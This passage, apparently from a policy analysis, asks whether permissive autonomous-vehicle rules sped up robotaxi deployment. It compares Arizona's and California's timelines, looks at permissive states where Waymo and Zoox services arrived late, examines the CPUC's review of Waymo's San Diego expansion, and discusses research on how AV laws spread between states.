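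Supporters of oversight can reply that one careless company damages the others. Smith argues in his written answers to the Senate committee that dishonesty harms the whole industry's reputation. But requiring permits does not guarantee useful public data. When The Regulatory Review examined California's system, more than 50 companies held testing permits, and their incident reports contained almost no information relevant to safety.

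Some of the evidence has changed since these critics wrote. In 2023 Koopman said that no independently vetted data showed that automated driving improved safety, but the 2026 IIHS study found fewer crashes for Waymo. The notes to *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman*, a podcast episode from September 2026, raise narrower objections: the software changes, remote operators play a part, and a good record in a few cities does not prove safety in new cities or at much larger scale.

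If oversight speeds lasting deployment, regulators should have stopped weak companies before they caused serious harm, and services under review should have had fewer suspensions than lightly regulated ones. Lightly regulated services that grew for years without a serious incident or backlash would count against this view, especially if reviewers elsewhere had stopped no company that looser rules would have allowed. Supporters of oversight can cite the crash that ended Uber's program in permissive Arizona, and skeptics can cite the one that ended Cruise's in California, which had granted it permits.

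### Where the three cases part

| Question | Permissive rules sped up AVs | Rules only moved AVs | Oversight speeds lasting service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is permission enough? | Largely | No, the technology, money and roads must be ready | No, the public must also trust the service |
| Is permission needed? | Yes, early and in many places | Yes, but only in a few places | Yes, after some check on safety |
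| Do loose rules cost safety? | No, delay costs lives | Not much, since engineering matters more | Yes, they reward cutting corners |
| Does a crash cost more time than a permit? | Usually not | Neither changes the date much | Yes |

Researchers can test whether permission is enough for deployment by looking at permissive states with few driverless cars. To show that permission is needed, they would have to find a company that was ready to operate but couldn't because of a rule. Even then, the rule might have delayed service only locally if the company could launch elsewhere.

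Judging the effect of rules on safety requires comparing crash rates for the same company on similar roads under different rules. Comparing Waymo in one state with Tesla in another would mix the effect of the rules with differences in the quality of the companies. Advocates of permissive rules also count the lives lost to delay, which the Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* calls an "invisible graveyard." Supporters of oversight also count harms not included in crash counts, such as blocked fire trucks.

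A permit review speeds up deployment only if it prevents more delay, on average, than it causes. Suppose a review delays a service by six months and a serious crash would delay it by three years. The review would have to lower the chance of that crash by more than about 17 percentage points to save time. It could also save competitors time if one company's crash would stop them all, but if the crash would stop only the company at fault, reviewing everyone delays careful companies for little benefit.

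## Arizona and California compared date by date

Arizona and California share a border, and Waymo and Uber tested cars in both. The two states had very different rules for most of a decade, so if permissive rules brought driverless cars sooner, a comparison of the two should show it. The comparison is imperfect because the companies chose where to go and each government could watch the other, but the dates still limit how much time Arizona could have saved.

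| Date | California | Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Law requires a driver in test cars and state approval for any other use | No specific rules |
| September 2014 | Testing rules take effect | |
| August 2015 | | Governor's first order supports testing |
| December 2015 | Draft rules bar driverless cars from public use | |
| April 2016 | | Google announces testing around Phoenix |
| September 2016 | Revised draft opens a path for driverless cars | |
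| December 2016 | DMV revokes the registrations of Uber's cars | Uber's cars arrive |
| November 2017 | | Waymo announces cars with no safety driver in Chandler |
| March 2018 | | Second order sets conditions for cars with nobody aboard |
| April 2018 | DMV begins accepting driverless applications | |
| October 2018 | Waymo gets the first driverless testing permit | |
| Summer 2019 | | Waymo gives selected riders driverless trips |
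| October 2020 | | Waymo opens driverless service to the public |
| September 2021 | DMV issues deployment permits to Cruise and Waymo | |
| June 2022 | Cruise may charge for driverless rides at night | |
| August 2023 | Waymo may charge for driverless rides in San Francisco | |
| August 2026 | CPUC approves a much wider area for Waymo | |

### California's route to driverless rules

California was also permissive at first. In *SB 1298* (2012), the California Legislature noted that the state neither prohibited nor specifically regulated AVs, and it kept things that way until 120 days after the DMV adopted rules. Google began working on self-driving cars in 2009, about five years before California required a permit.

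Under the 2012 law, a company testing a car needed $5 million in insurance and a driver in the seat who could take over immediately. For any other use, it had to apply to the DMV and wait for approval. If the car could run with nobody inside, the approval could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the application.

The DMV finished the testing rules first, and they took effect in September 2014. Autoblog (2014) reported that a one-year permit for 10 vehicles and 20 drivers cost only $150. But until April 2018, every test car in California needed a person in the driver's seat. This period of about three and a half years is the only time when California's rules could have held back a company that no longer needed that person.

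The California DMV released its first draft rules for public use of autonomous vehicles on December 16, 2015. According to its *Summary of Draft Autonomous Vehicles Deployment Regulations* (2015), each car would need a licensed driver with a special state certificate, who would monitor the car at all times and be responsible for its traffic violations. The draft excluded cars that could run without a driver because, the DMV said, manufacturers first needed more experience testing them on public roads. No company could have gained that experience in California, since the DMV's testing rules required a driver in every car.

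Google was "gravely disappointed" by the draft, according to eWeek. Robohub's *California's new DMV regulations may kill the state's robocar lead* (2015) explains that Google had concluded from its research that switching control between a person and the software was dangerous. The draft therefore effectively forbade the kind of car the company planned to build.

The DMV dropped the exclusion nine months later. California DMV's *Invitation to Pre-Notice Public Discussions on Proposed Regulations* (2016) sets out a revised draft under which companies could test and then deploy driverless cars. A company would first need a state permit for driverless testing and at least one annual report of the times its software had unexpectedly handed over control. The DMV began the formal process in March 2017 and revised the text twice that autumn, according to its published timeline. The agency started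 accepting applications on April 2, 2018, 39 months after the legislature's deadline of January 2015.

### Arizona's two orders

On August 25, 2015, Governor Doug Ducey ordered Arizona's agencies to support AV testing. Insurance Journal reported that the order allowed cars without a safety driver, but the U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation* summarizes it as requiring a licensed person to monitor and operate the vehicle. Phoenix New Times' *New Rules* (March 2018) reports that officials were never very clear about the order's limits, and that the oversight committee created by the order had met once or perhaps twice.

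This ambiguity mattered less in Arizona than it would have in California. California's law kept an AV off public roads unless it met the testing conditions or had an approval, so a company in doubt had to wait there but could go ahead in Arizona. In its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016), the Arizona Department of Transportation advertised that nothing in state law prevented testing and that AVs had the same registration requirements as any other vehicle.

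On November 7, 2017, Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, announced that its minivans were driving in part of Chandler with nobody at the wheel. Korosec (2017), in *Google's Waymo Is Launching a Driverless Ride-Hailing Service*, put the number of these minivans at about 100, which is probably too high. Four months later, Phoenix New Times wrote that most, if not all, of the test vehicles on the area's roads still had drivers. Even in 2020, before the public opening in October, only 5 to 10 percent of rides were driverless, according to Waymo (2020).

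Ducey's second order, on March 1, 2018, gave driverless cars a clear legal basis but attached conditions. Companies already running them had 60 days to register, and the state could order a company to stop if it didn't file the required statement. Ducey's spokesman told the Arizona Daily Star that the state didn't want a company putting "some jalopy with bad technology" on the road. Smith, the law professor, read the order as permitting commercial robotaxi services as well as testing. The 2021 law based on the order passed the House 59 to 0 and the Senate 26 to 1 (Arizona House of Representatives, *HB 2813*).

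### Why the companies went to Arizona

Google announced in April 2016, four months after California's first draft, that it would expand testing to the Phoenix area. Reuters' *Google Is Expanding Self-Driving Car Testing to This City* (2016) quotes Jennifer Haroon, the project's head of business operations, who said Arizona welcomed research and was a place where companies could "set up roots." She also mentioned extreme heat and dust, which would test the sensors. Google was then in a public dispute with California over the draft. But Phoenix was its fourth test city, after Mountain View, Austin and Kirkland, Washington, and it started there with four cars that mapped the streets.

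Six years later, Chris Ludwick of Waymo gave a fuller explanation in Tech Brew's *Why some robotaxi companies are looking for their Goldilocks cities*. He and his colleagues had toured the area in 2016 to choose a site for the first commercial robotaxi program. He said Phoenix had wide, fast roads with speed limits of up to 45 miles an hour, which made it hard enough to be useful. It also had newer streets than older cities and fewer pedestrians and cyclists, so Waymo could start a business without solving every problem first. The article lists friendly regulation alongside the roads, the growing population and the lack of snow.

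Other companies gave similar reasons. GPEC's *Autonomous Vehicles Ecosystem*, a brochure from the Phoenix region's economic development council, quotes Cruise as saying that traffic there was more forgiving than at its other locations, which gave the company more latitude to try new features and hardware. Nuro, the delivery-robot company, mentioned the weather, the terrain and the welcome from Scottsdale's mayor. The council added that limited reporting and permitting requirements left more time for testing.

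Companies have reason to flatter their hosts, but these companies had little reason to lie about the roads and weather, which would have been the same under any law. The effect of a local welcome is harder to separate from that of loose rules, because a governor who invites companies in usually also keeps the rules loose.

The rules probably influenced where Waymo planned its first service. When Waymo was choosing a place to carry paying passengers, California had just proposed to keep driverless cars from the public, which gave the company good reason to look elsewhere even if it preferred California's roads. Phoenix's roads and weather explain why Waymo chose it over other permissive places.

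Uber's move is better known but weaker evidence. The company had refused to apply for a California testing permit, arguing that cars with safety drivers did not meet the state's definition of an autonomous vehicle. In December 2016 the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and the next day Uber sent its fleet to Arizona by truck (Somerville and Sage, 2016, *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*). Permits for 16 cars would have cost about $300 at the 2014 price, so Uber was not avoiding the fee, but California would have required it to report every crash and every time a driver took control.

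Kokalitcheva (2016) reported in *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State* that Uber already had a research partnership with the University of Arizona, and that a company spokesman would not comment on whether California's action had prompted the move to Arizona. Emails obtained by the Guardian later showed that Uber had begun testing in Phoenix in August 2016, according to The Hill's *Arizona governor, Uber kept self-driving car program secret*. The governor's office told ABC15 that the claim of secrecy was completely false.

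By March 2018 Uber was testing in San Francisco again, according to Insurance Journal, which was legal only with the kind of permit it had refused. California's enforcement sent one small fleet to a state where Uber was already working, and it did not keep the company away for long.

### Counting cars and companies

In March 2018, in the week of the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Insurance Journal reported that Arizona had more than 600 test vehicles on its roads and California had about 365. The Arizona figure came from Ducey's office and is probably a rough count, since the state registered test cars like any other vehicle.

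California had far more companies than Arizona. PropertyCasualty360 (2018) reported that 50 companies held permits there to test with a driver in February 2018. Insurance Journal named four in the Phoenix area: Uber, Waymo, General Motors and Intel. If those four ran nearly all of Arizona's cars, they averaged about 150 each, while California's permit holders averaged about seven. Arizona attracted a few large fleets, but most companies that wanted to test had signed up in California.

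California's testing requirements did not drive companies away in large numbers. The DMV's documents count 11 permit holders in December 2015, 15 in the autumn of 2016 and 23 in March 2017. The number reached 50 just over two years after the first count, while Arizona was recruiting companies. Some of the 50 may have held a permit without driving much. Even so, the prediction that California would lose its lead was more accurate for the number of cars than for the number of companies.

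Some driving did move out of California. Waymo's testing miles there nearly halved between 2016 and 2017, and Insurance Journal suggested that the state's reporting requirements might be the reason. However, the company's total grew quickly. Google took about seven years to drive its first 1.5 million autonomous miles, reaching that total by April 2016, and Waymo (2018) reported more than 10 million by October 2018.

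That growth rules out the simplest version of the relocation argument, in which Arizona gained exactly what California lost, but it does not show that Arizona's rules caused it. Most of the new miles had a safety driver aboard, which California also allowed, and Waymo had more cars by then. Phoenix's easier roads and lighter reporting may have helped Waymo run a larger fleet, but the totals are not enough to separate those causes.

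### How many months Arizona could have saved

The estimate for driverless testing starts on November 7, 2017, when Waymo announced its driverless cars in Chandler. It assumes, with some support, that the cars were not ready much earlier. In October 2015 Google gave Steve Mahan, who is blind, a ride through Austin without a human driver, in a car with a top speed of 25 miles an hour. Although the company could test in both Texas and Arizona for the next two years, it did not begin regular driverless testing until late 2017.

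How much time Arizona saved after that depends on what Waymo would otherwise have done.

| Without Arizona, Waymo would have | Driverless testing brought forward by | Driverless service brought forward by |
|---|---|---|
| Gone to another permissive state | 0 months | 0 months |
| Waited for the earliest California date | 5 months | 20 months |
| Waited until California actually let Waymo proceed | 12 months | 34 to 50 months |

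The zeros are based on the assumption that another permissive state would have suited Waymo equally well. Texas is the obvious candidate, because Google had been testing in Austin since 2015 and had already given a driverless ride there. Austin might have been a somewhat harder place to start, in which case the true figures are a little above zero.

The 5 months run from the Chandler announcement to April 2, 2018, when the DMV began taking applications. This assumes that Waymo would have applied on the first day and received a permit almost at once. The 12 months run to October 30, 2018, when Waymo received California's first driverless testing permit, which covered about three dozen cars in Santa Clara County (Shepardson and Sage, 2018, *Waymo gets first California OK for driverless testing without backup driver*). Twelve months may overstate the effect, because Waymo was already testing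 without drivers in Chandler and had less reason to hurry its California application.

Few other companies were waiting. Waymo received that permit nearly seven months after applications opened and was then the only company with one, although 50 had held permits to test with a driver in February. Cruise, which was based in San Francisco, did not get permission for driverless testing until October 2020 (California DMV, 2021), 30 months after applications opened. If companies held back mainly because their cars were not ready, California's ban on driverless testing delayed at most a few of them.

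Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix to everyone on October 8, 2020. The earliest California date to compare with that is June 2022, 20 months later, when the CPUC allowed Cruise to charge for driverless night rides in parts of San Francisco. The CPUC let Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco in August 2023, 34 months after the Phoenix opening.

The 50-month gap runs from June 2019, the earliest possible start of paid driverless rides in Arizona, to August 2023. Bloomberg's *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020) reported that a few hundred selected customers began taking driverless rides in the summer of 2019. Waymo wrote in October 2020 that it had offered paid driverless rides for the past year. The June 2019 start assumes that the first of those customers were paying from that month.

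All the service figures compare suburban Phoenix with San Francisco, where robotaxis are much harder to operate. It would be fairer to compare Phoenix with the quiet suburbs near Waymo's headquarters in Mountain View, where its 2018 permit allowed driverless testing. Waymo never opened a paid driverless service there in those years, perhaps because it already had one in Phoenix. If Arizona had not been an option, the company might have tried a California suburb first and started well before August 2023.

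Before the CPUC created its deployment programs in 2020, no company could legally charge for driverless rides in California, even in a suburb that was easy to drive in. This is the clearest case of a California rule that would have delayed service if Waymo could not have operated elsewhere.

The largest figures also assume that California's dates would have been the same without Arizona. If Waymo needed its Phoenix experience to satisfy the DMV or to drive well in San Francisco, California's service would have come later without it, and Arizona saved more time than the table shows. The dates can't show whether Waymo needed that experience, but they suggest that permission was not the main constraint in Arizona. Waymo received a state permit to run a ride-hailing company there in early 2018, Smart Cities Dive reported, and a spokeswoman expected the driverless service to start later that year.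 The service opened to the public in October 2020, more than two and a half years after the permit. For most of that time, Waymo kept safety drivers in nearly all its cars despite having the state's permission.

The advocates' claim is therefore strongest for local access, since people in the Phoenix suburbs could use a driverless taxi years before people in San Francisco. Arizona's rules alone may have made almost no difference to the frontier of deployment. The larger numbers show how much permissive rules contributed if every state would otherwise have followed California.

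### Whether Arizona hurried California

California's regulators made their main change before Uber left for Arizona, so the company's departure can't explain it. A change after Uber left would have been the clearest sign of competition from Arizona. The DMV opened the path for driverless cars in its revised draft of September 30, 2016, almost three months before Uber moved its cars out of the state. The agency attributed the changes to public workshops, a review by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and federal guidance that NHTSA had released that month.

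Google's move to Phoenix came nearly six months before the revised draft. Google had also objected strongly to the December 2015 version, and its complaints may have had more influence because it had somewhere else to go. The DMV's documents can't confirm this or rule it out, since an agency would have little reason to write that it had given way to pressure.

According to the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017), the agency considered prohibiting driverless testing but decided against it because the technology was advancing rapidly and it wanted testing to begin on vehicles that could improve people's mobility. The agency may have had Arizona in mind as evidence of that progress, although Waymo's cars there still had safety drivers in March 2017.

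The DMV showed little urgency after Uber left. It published its formal proposal 11 weeks later and held a hearing in April 2017, but took until October to release a revised text. That text already covered driverless testing and deployment, so Waymo's November announcement could have sped up only the last steps. The DMV revised the rules once more on November 30 and submitted them for final approval in January, and the state approved them on February 26.

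In 2015 California's DMV also put off rules for heavy commercial vehicles, and the state did not allow driverless heavy trucks until April 2026, although permissive states were open to them. Driverless cars might also have waited much longer without outside pressure. But the delay for trucks suggests that rivalry between states was not enough on its own to make the DMV act. Google, a large local company that wanted driverless cars and had complained publicly, may have influenced the DMV more than Arizona did.

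California also influenced other states. Eno Center for Transportation's *California Prepares Driverless Testing Regulations for the Next Wave of AVs* reports that a handful of states copied California's early laws nearly word for word. Arizona did not, but Ducey issued his second order three days after California's final approval. His staff attributed the order to the September 2017 federal guidelines and rapid progress in the technology, and Phoenix New Times noted that news articles had raised questions about the lack of rules. The two states' rules were more similar afterward, since California now allowed driverless cars with a permit and Arizona required a written statement for them.

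### California's second approval, from 2021 to 2026

Since 2021, the longest documented waits for robotaxis in California have been between approval by the DMV and approval by the CPUC. The DMV gave Cruise and Waymo deployment permits on September 30, 2021. Cruise's permit covered night driving in parts of San Francisco at up to 30 miles an hour, and Waymo's covered parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties at up to 65. Cruise then waited 8 months for the CPUC's permission to charge for driverless rides, and Waymo waited 22 months.

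Regulation may not have caused all of that delay. Tech Brew reported that in late 2022 Waymo was giving driverless rides in San Francisco only to its own employees. The company may have been cautious, or it may still have lacked the CPUC permit it needed to carry the public in driverless cars.

The same sequence occurred when Waymo sought a much larger area. The DMV approved it in November 2025, and the CPUC followed almost nine months later, on August 14, 2026. Waymo applied to the CPUC in January, so the commission's review took about seven of those months. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) describes the new territory as the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento, and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border.

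Waymo expected to prepare for driverless service in San Diego later that summer, so the CPUC's review may have delayed service there by some months. In Sacramento, Waymo was still validating its technology when the approval came. It also said that it would not launch everywhere in the new area at once, and an earlier decision would have changed little in the places where it planned to launch later.

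By August 2026 Waymo was serving the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and Los Angeles in California, along with Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It reported more than 220 million driverless miles in total, according to Maxwell. Waymo had driven about 20 million of those in the Phoenix area by September 2024, so Arizona's early lead accounts for less than a tenth of the total. Waymo may still have learned more from those first miles than from later ones, since it had no earlier driverless service to learn from.

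## Places that gave permission and got few driverless cars

Arizona was one of many places that allowed driverless cars before any company had a service to offer. Michigan, Nevada, Georgia, Colorado, North Carolina and Florida legalized running cars with nobody inside between 2016 and 2019, and Germany did so in 2021. Permission was not enough to bring driverless services to these places early. Some got them six to nine years after legalization, and the others still had none in September 2026.

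### Legal dates and service dates

The table compares the date when driverless operation became lawful with the date of the first public driverless service by Waymo or Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. It leaves out small shuttle projects, some of which may have run without a driver earlier.

| Place | Driverless operation lawful | First public service by Waymo or Zoox | Years between | Main reasons for the gap |
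|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | December 2016 | None by mid-September 2026 | More than 9 | Winter weather, company plans |
| Nevada | June 2017 (law signed) | September 2025, Zoox in Las Vegas | 8 | Technical readiness, company plans |
| Georgia | July 2017 | June 2025, Waymo in Atlanta | 8 | Company plans |
| Colorado | 2017 | September 2026, Waymo in Denver | 9 | Technical readiness, winter weather |
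| North Carolina | December 2017 | None by mid-September 2026 | More than 8 | Company plans |
| Florida | July 2019 | January 2026, Waymo in Miami | 6.5 | Money, company plans |
| Germany | July 2021 | None by mid-September 2026 | More than 5 | Company plans, further approvals |

States that passed laws earlier did not consistently get driverless services earlier. Michigan acted first but had no service from either company, and Florida, the last of the six to act, had driverless taxis before Colorado. The six states passed their laws over more than two and a half years, but the four services opened within 15 months of each other, while Waymo was expanding across the country.

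Part of each gap has little to do with the place, because no company offered driverless rides to the general public anywhere until Waymo did so in Phoenix in October 2020. Counted from then, Georgia waited less than five years and Colorado almost six. But in those years Waymo started charging for driverless rides in San Francisco and expanded to Los Angeles, where it needed approval from two agencies, before it opened in Atlanta, Miami or Las Vegas. Waymo had engineers near San Francisco, and both California cities had large taxi markets. This is the best evidence in the group that permission was not enough, because Waymo passed over states that would have let it in more easily.

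### What held up each place

**Florida.** The Florida Senate's *CS/HB 311* (2019) provides that a fully autonomous vehicle needs no human operator. Governor Ron DeSantis thanked its sponsors for making Florida "the most autonomous vehicle-friendly state in the country," according to the Florida Governor's Office (2019). Even before the bill passed, companies needed no special permit and could leave the car empty if a remote operator stood by, according to an article on Mondaq written while the bill was pending. The article also called Florida a hotbed of AV activity.

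That activity was slow to produce a service. Argo AI, backed by Ford and Volkswagen, ran cars without drivers for its own employees in Miami in 2022, but closed that October when its backers stopped funding it. Florida's law allowed the driverless testing, but Argo still needed investors to continue. Waymo opened in Miami in January 2026 and in Orlando a month later.

**Nevada.** In 2011 Nevada became the first state to authorize AVs. Its legislature passed a broader law in 2017, partly to attract the industry, according to *Research Brief on Autonomous Vehicles* (Stinnesbeck, 2017), written for the legislature's research office. That law, *Assembly Bill No. 69* (Nevada Legislature, 2017), lets a Level 4 car run with nobody inside if it can reach a reasonably safe state after its system fails. The law also voids local rules on AVs and bars the state's motor vehicle department from adding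 its own requirements.

Nevada is permissive about autonomous driving, but a company that charges for rides needs a permit from the Nevada Transportation Authority. One provision of the rules for such companies, the authority's *706B.Sec. 51-1* (2018), took effect in August 2018. Fortune (2025) reported that Zoox opened free rides to the public in Las Vegas seven years later, on September 10, 2025. Zoox had dropped its plan to begin charging by the end of that year.

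Zoox needed both state and federal approval to charge for rides in Las Vegas. In August 2025, a spokeswoman for the Authority told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that the state permit was waiting on several compliance items from the company. Zoox needed federal approval because its car has no steering wheel, and received it on July 30, 2026, according to PBS's *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). The Star's *Amazon's Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026) gives a start date 11 days later. The short interval suggests that the federal decision was the last obstacle, which a looser Nevada law would not have removed.

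Waymo's cars have steering wheels, so it did not face that obstacle, but it still did not open in Las Vegas until September 14, 2026. KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas* describes this as the company's first move into Nevada. The state had approved paid service by Waymo, Tesla and Aviari on August 20. According to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026), Tesla may run up to 5,000 cars in its first year and the other two up to 1,000 each. Waymo had about 3,500 cars in the whole country in August, fewer than Nevada will let Tesla run in one county. The companies' supply of cars will probably limit service there long before the caps do.

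A 2017 Colorado law lets AVs drive anywhere in the state if they obey state and federal road rules. When Waymo announced its plans for Denver in September 2025, The Colorado Sun attributed the delay mainly to the difficulty of the technology. It added that Cruise and the truck developer Embark, which had been testing in California and elsewhere, had since suspended operations or shut down. It also described Waymo's expansion that autumn as a move into places with winter weather. Waymo's new car, the Ojai, has heated, self-cleaning sensors (The Colorado Sun, 2026), so snow was an engineering problem the company had to solve before it could offer year-round service in Denver.

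**Michigan.** In early 2015 Michigan allowed AVs only for testing, and its legislature opened the roads to driverless cars in December 2016. The state had carmakers, engineers and a friendly law, a combination most permissive states lacked. Yet General Motors, based in Detroit, launched its subsidiary Cruise's driverless taxis in San Francisco. Kyle Vogt's argument about learning from difficult traffic explains some of that choice, and Michigan's winters may explain more. By August 2026 Waymo's published map of cities included Detroit, but Quartz (2026) had listed no Michigan city among those the company served in July.

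Georgia and North Carolina both passed AV laws in 2017, and both require little of AV companies beyond what they require of other vehicle owners. Waymo began carrying the public in Atlanta in June 2025, through Uber's app. Fourteen months later, Charlotte was on Waymo's map but still had no public service. Greater Atlanta has more than twice as many people as greater Charlotte, so a ride-hailing company with a limited number of cars would naturally go there first.

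Germany's 2021 law allows Level 4 vehicles in regular traffic without a driver, but only under a permit regime. Each vehicle needs an operating permit, the authorities must approve the area where it runs, and a person must supervise it, possibly remotely. Developers such as Volkswagen were still testing with safety drivers aboard in 2025. Munich was among Waymo's planned cities in September 2026, according to Engadget's *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public in Denver*. Germany tests the effect of permissive law less well than the American states do, because the extra approvals and the state of the technology could each explain the wait.

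Local officials in the United States ranked the obstacles in a similar order. *Technology is Outpacing State Automated Vehicle Policy* (Fleming, 2020), a paper from the University of California, Davis, drew on a survey of city projects by Bloomberg Philanthropies and the Aspen Institute. Cities often named state regulation as a barrier to AV pilots, but generally ranked it below a lack of money and project staff. Many of these projects were shuttles, which depend on public budgets more than robotaxis do.

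### Three openings on one day

On September 1, 2026, Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Axios, *Waymo officially launches in Denver on Tuesday*, 2026). Each state had different rules. Florida required no state permit for driverless cars. Colorado let the cars drive without prior approval, though its utilities commission had signaled that it would license Waymo and require insurance, according to Hoodline (2026). California required decisions by both the DMV and the CPUC.

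Waymo had prepared San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver as a group. On July 8, it announced in *From the road* (2026) that its cars would soon drive in all four cities without a specialist, carrying only employees at first. Similarly, that February it had opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando on the same day, which *Ready to Ride* (2026) describes as Waymo's first opening in several cities at once.

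When several cities open together, it suggests that something inside the company set the date, such as new software, a delivery of cars or a newly trained support team. In 2026, a likely cause is Waymo's Ojai vehicle. Waymo had about 300 of them in its commercial fleet when AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026) reported that Denver, Las Vegas and San Diego would follow the first three markets later in the year. A Waymo manager, Chris Bonelli, told The Colorado Sun that the company had to meet strict internal targets for safety and ride quality before it opened anywhere. Waymo would have reason to say this even if it weren't true, but Denver supports it, because Colorado's law had not changed since Waymo arrived.

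A new service can also be much smaller than the law allows. Waymo could legally drive anywhere in Colorado's roughly 104,000 square miles, but it started with 60 square miles of Denver and, in August, a couple dozen cars. It invited riders gradually from a list of tens of thousands, so most people in Denver could not take a driverless taxi on September 1.

Still, simultaneous openings cannot show that rules never affect the date, because Waymo chose the cities in each group and is unlikely to have spent a year preparing one where it expected to be refused. The dates suggest only that, among cities where Waymo could get permission, the kind of permission made little visible difference to when it opened.

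### Whether the permit held back San Diego

San Diego could be an exception, because the California Public Utilities Commission took much longer than usual to approve service there. Its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates for this request and the two expansions before it.

| Expansion | DMV approval | Waymo's filing with the CPUC | CPUC staff approval | Days of CPUC review |
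|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles and part of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 11, 2024 | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 42 |
| More of the Peninsula and San Jose | March 17, 2025 | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 |
| San Diego, Sacramento and other areas | November 21, 2025 | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 198 |

If the third review had taken 54 days, Waymo would have received approval on March 23, more than five months before it opened. That is roughly the longest delay the CPUC could have caused.

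The CPUC had some reasons for the longer review. San Diego's transit agency protested that cities had no say over where AVs went and that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, as had happened in San Francisco during a power outage in December 2025. The agency's taxi committee also protested, fearing for drivers' jobs. CPUC staff rejected both protests because they objected to policy the commission had already settled. But on May 1 staff asked Waymo how it kept unaccompanied children out of its cars and how it protected riders during major disruptions. Waymo answered two weeks later, and nobody protested its answer. The review continued for 78 days after the comment period closed.

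Waymo could not know when the review of its San Diego request would end. Under California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) rules that Insurance Journal described in 2024, an application not approved within 30 days can be suspended for up to 120 days, and then for another 180. The first suspension ran to June 27, according to a CPUC status page. A second could have lasted until late December. A company planning depots, staff and cars might put off some of that spending until it had an answer, and official dates would not show that delay.

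Other evidence points to a short delay or none. Waymo had filed its two earlier requests within nine days of the DMV's decision, but took 68 days to file this one. It may have needed the time to revise its safety plan for the Ojai or respond to the December outage, but it doesn't seem to have been waiting to open. The DMV's approval had covered driverless operation in San Diego since November, and in San Francisco Waymo had given its employees driverless rides before the CPUC let it charge the public. Yet it didn't announce employee rides in San Diego until July, when it also announced them in Tampa and Denver, where no such review was under way. Maxwell reported that Waymo was still preparing its San Diego service on the day of the CPUC's approval, and the service opened 18 days later.

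If the CPUC had decided earlier, Waymo might have opened in San Diego first. It already had staff, cars and several years of experience in California, so San Diego could have been easier to add than Denver. In that case, the permit process delayed San Diego by up to five months. If Waymo would have opened all three cities together anyway, the process caused no delay. The company's preparations make the second possibility more likely, though Waymo may have planned them around the date when it expected the CPUC to decide.

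Las Vegas is slight evidence that a permit can still delay an opening at the last stage. The city was in the July group with the other three but opened 13 days after them, and the permit may have been the reason. Nevada's decision came six days after California's, and the state would issue the permit only after its staff had checked that Waymo met the conditions.

### How the laws spread

Many of these states passed their laws long before a company could use them, so the legislators must have had other reasons. They may have been engaged in regulatory competition, or in learning, in which officials copy a rule because it seems to have worked elsewhere. Competition would mean that companies' choices of location were driving the rules, but learning could have spread the same rules without any company moving.

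In *The Future of AI Is in the States*, Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues (2023) expected states to copy one another and to compete. State legislators often point to neighboring states when they argue for a new policy, and companies can use the rivalry to win favorable terms. A company can also settle where the rules suit it and then press other places to follow, which is close to the last step of the advocates' argument. Mallinson and his colleagues compared state laws passed from 2010 to 2023 and found large differences in testing, insurance, licensing and operator requirements.

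*Policy Learning and the Diffusion of Autonomous Vehicle Policy* (2024), a Penn State study published in *State and Local Government Review*, tested the two explanations more directly. The researchers combined interviews with a dyadic analysis, a statistical method in which each observation is a pair of states. This method tests whether a state is more likely to adopt a policy like its partner's when the two share features such as a border, similar politics or membership in the same organizations. The researchers found substantial evidence that states learned from one another, with help from intergovernmental organizations and private companies. They also examined competition, but the abstract reports no comparable finding for it.

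The result weakens the idea that states passed the early laws to compete for cars. It does not rule out competition, partly because companies were among those showing legislators how other states wrote their laws. In doing so, they were lobbying as well as passing on information. General Motors, the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers and a coalition that included Waymo, Uber, Lyft, Ford and Volvo testified in favor of Nevada's 2017 law, according to the Pahrump Valley Times' *Industry embraces Nevada autonomous vehicle law*.

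### Measuring what the laws did

The Penn State study explains why states adopted AV laws, but not whether the laws brought more testing, investment or patents. *Revolutionizing our Roadways* (Wagner, 2015), written for the Texas A&M Transportation Institute, advised Texas on AV legislation when only four states and Washington, DC, had passed such laws. Several states had publicly promoted their laws as a way to attract a growing industry, but Wagner found "insufficient data to determine the effect of legislative measures" on it. He saw a case for a "wait and see" approach, since the industry and its rules were still changing and Texas could learn from other states before writing its own. He also cautioned that a law might not attract AV companies, which weigh many other factors when they choose a location.

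Eight years later, Mallinson and colleagues still listed using differences between states to study the effects of policy as future research. Neither they nor Wagner, Fleming or the Penn State researchers estimated how much an AV law changed testing, investment or patenting. The claim that these laws attracted the industry therefore rests mostly on individual cases such as Arizona's.

A natural way to make an estimate is to compare states that adopted a law with states that did not, before and after. Let A₁ and A₂ be the average number of test cars in the adopting states before and after the law, and N₁ and N₂ the same averages in the other states. The estimated effect is

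(A₂ − A₁) − (N₂ − N₁).

The second bracket removes growth that would have happened anyway, for example from better sensors or a rush of investment. The method works if both groups would have followed the same trend without the law.

When an industry starts near zero, it is unclear what it means for two groups of states to follow the same trend. Suppose states that adopt a permissive law go from 10 test cars to 50, while other states go from 5 to 25. The first group gained 20 more cars than the second, so the law appears to have added 20 cars. But both groups grew fivefold, so by that measure the law appears to have had no effect. The data don't show which comparison is right.

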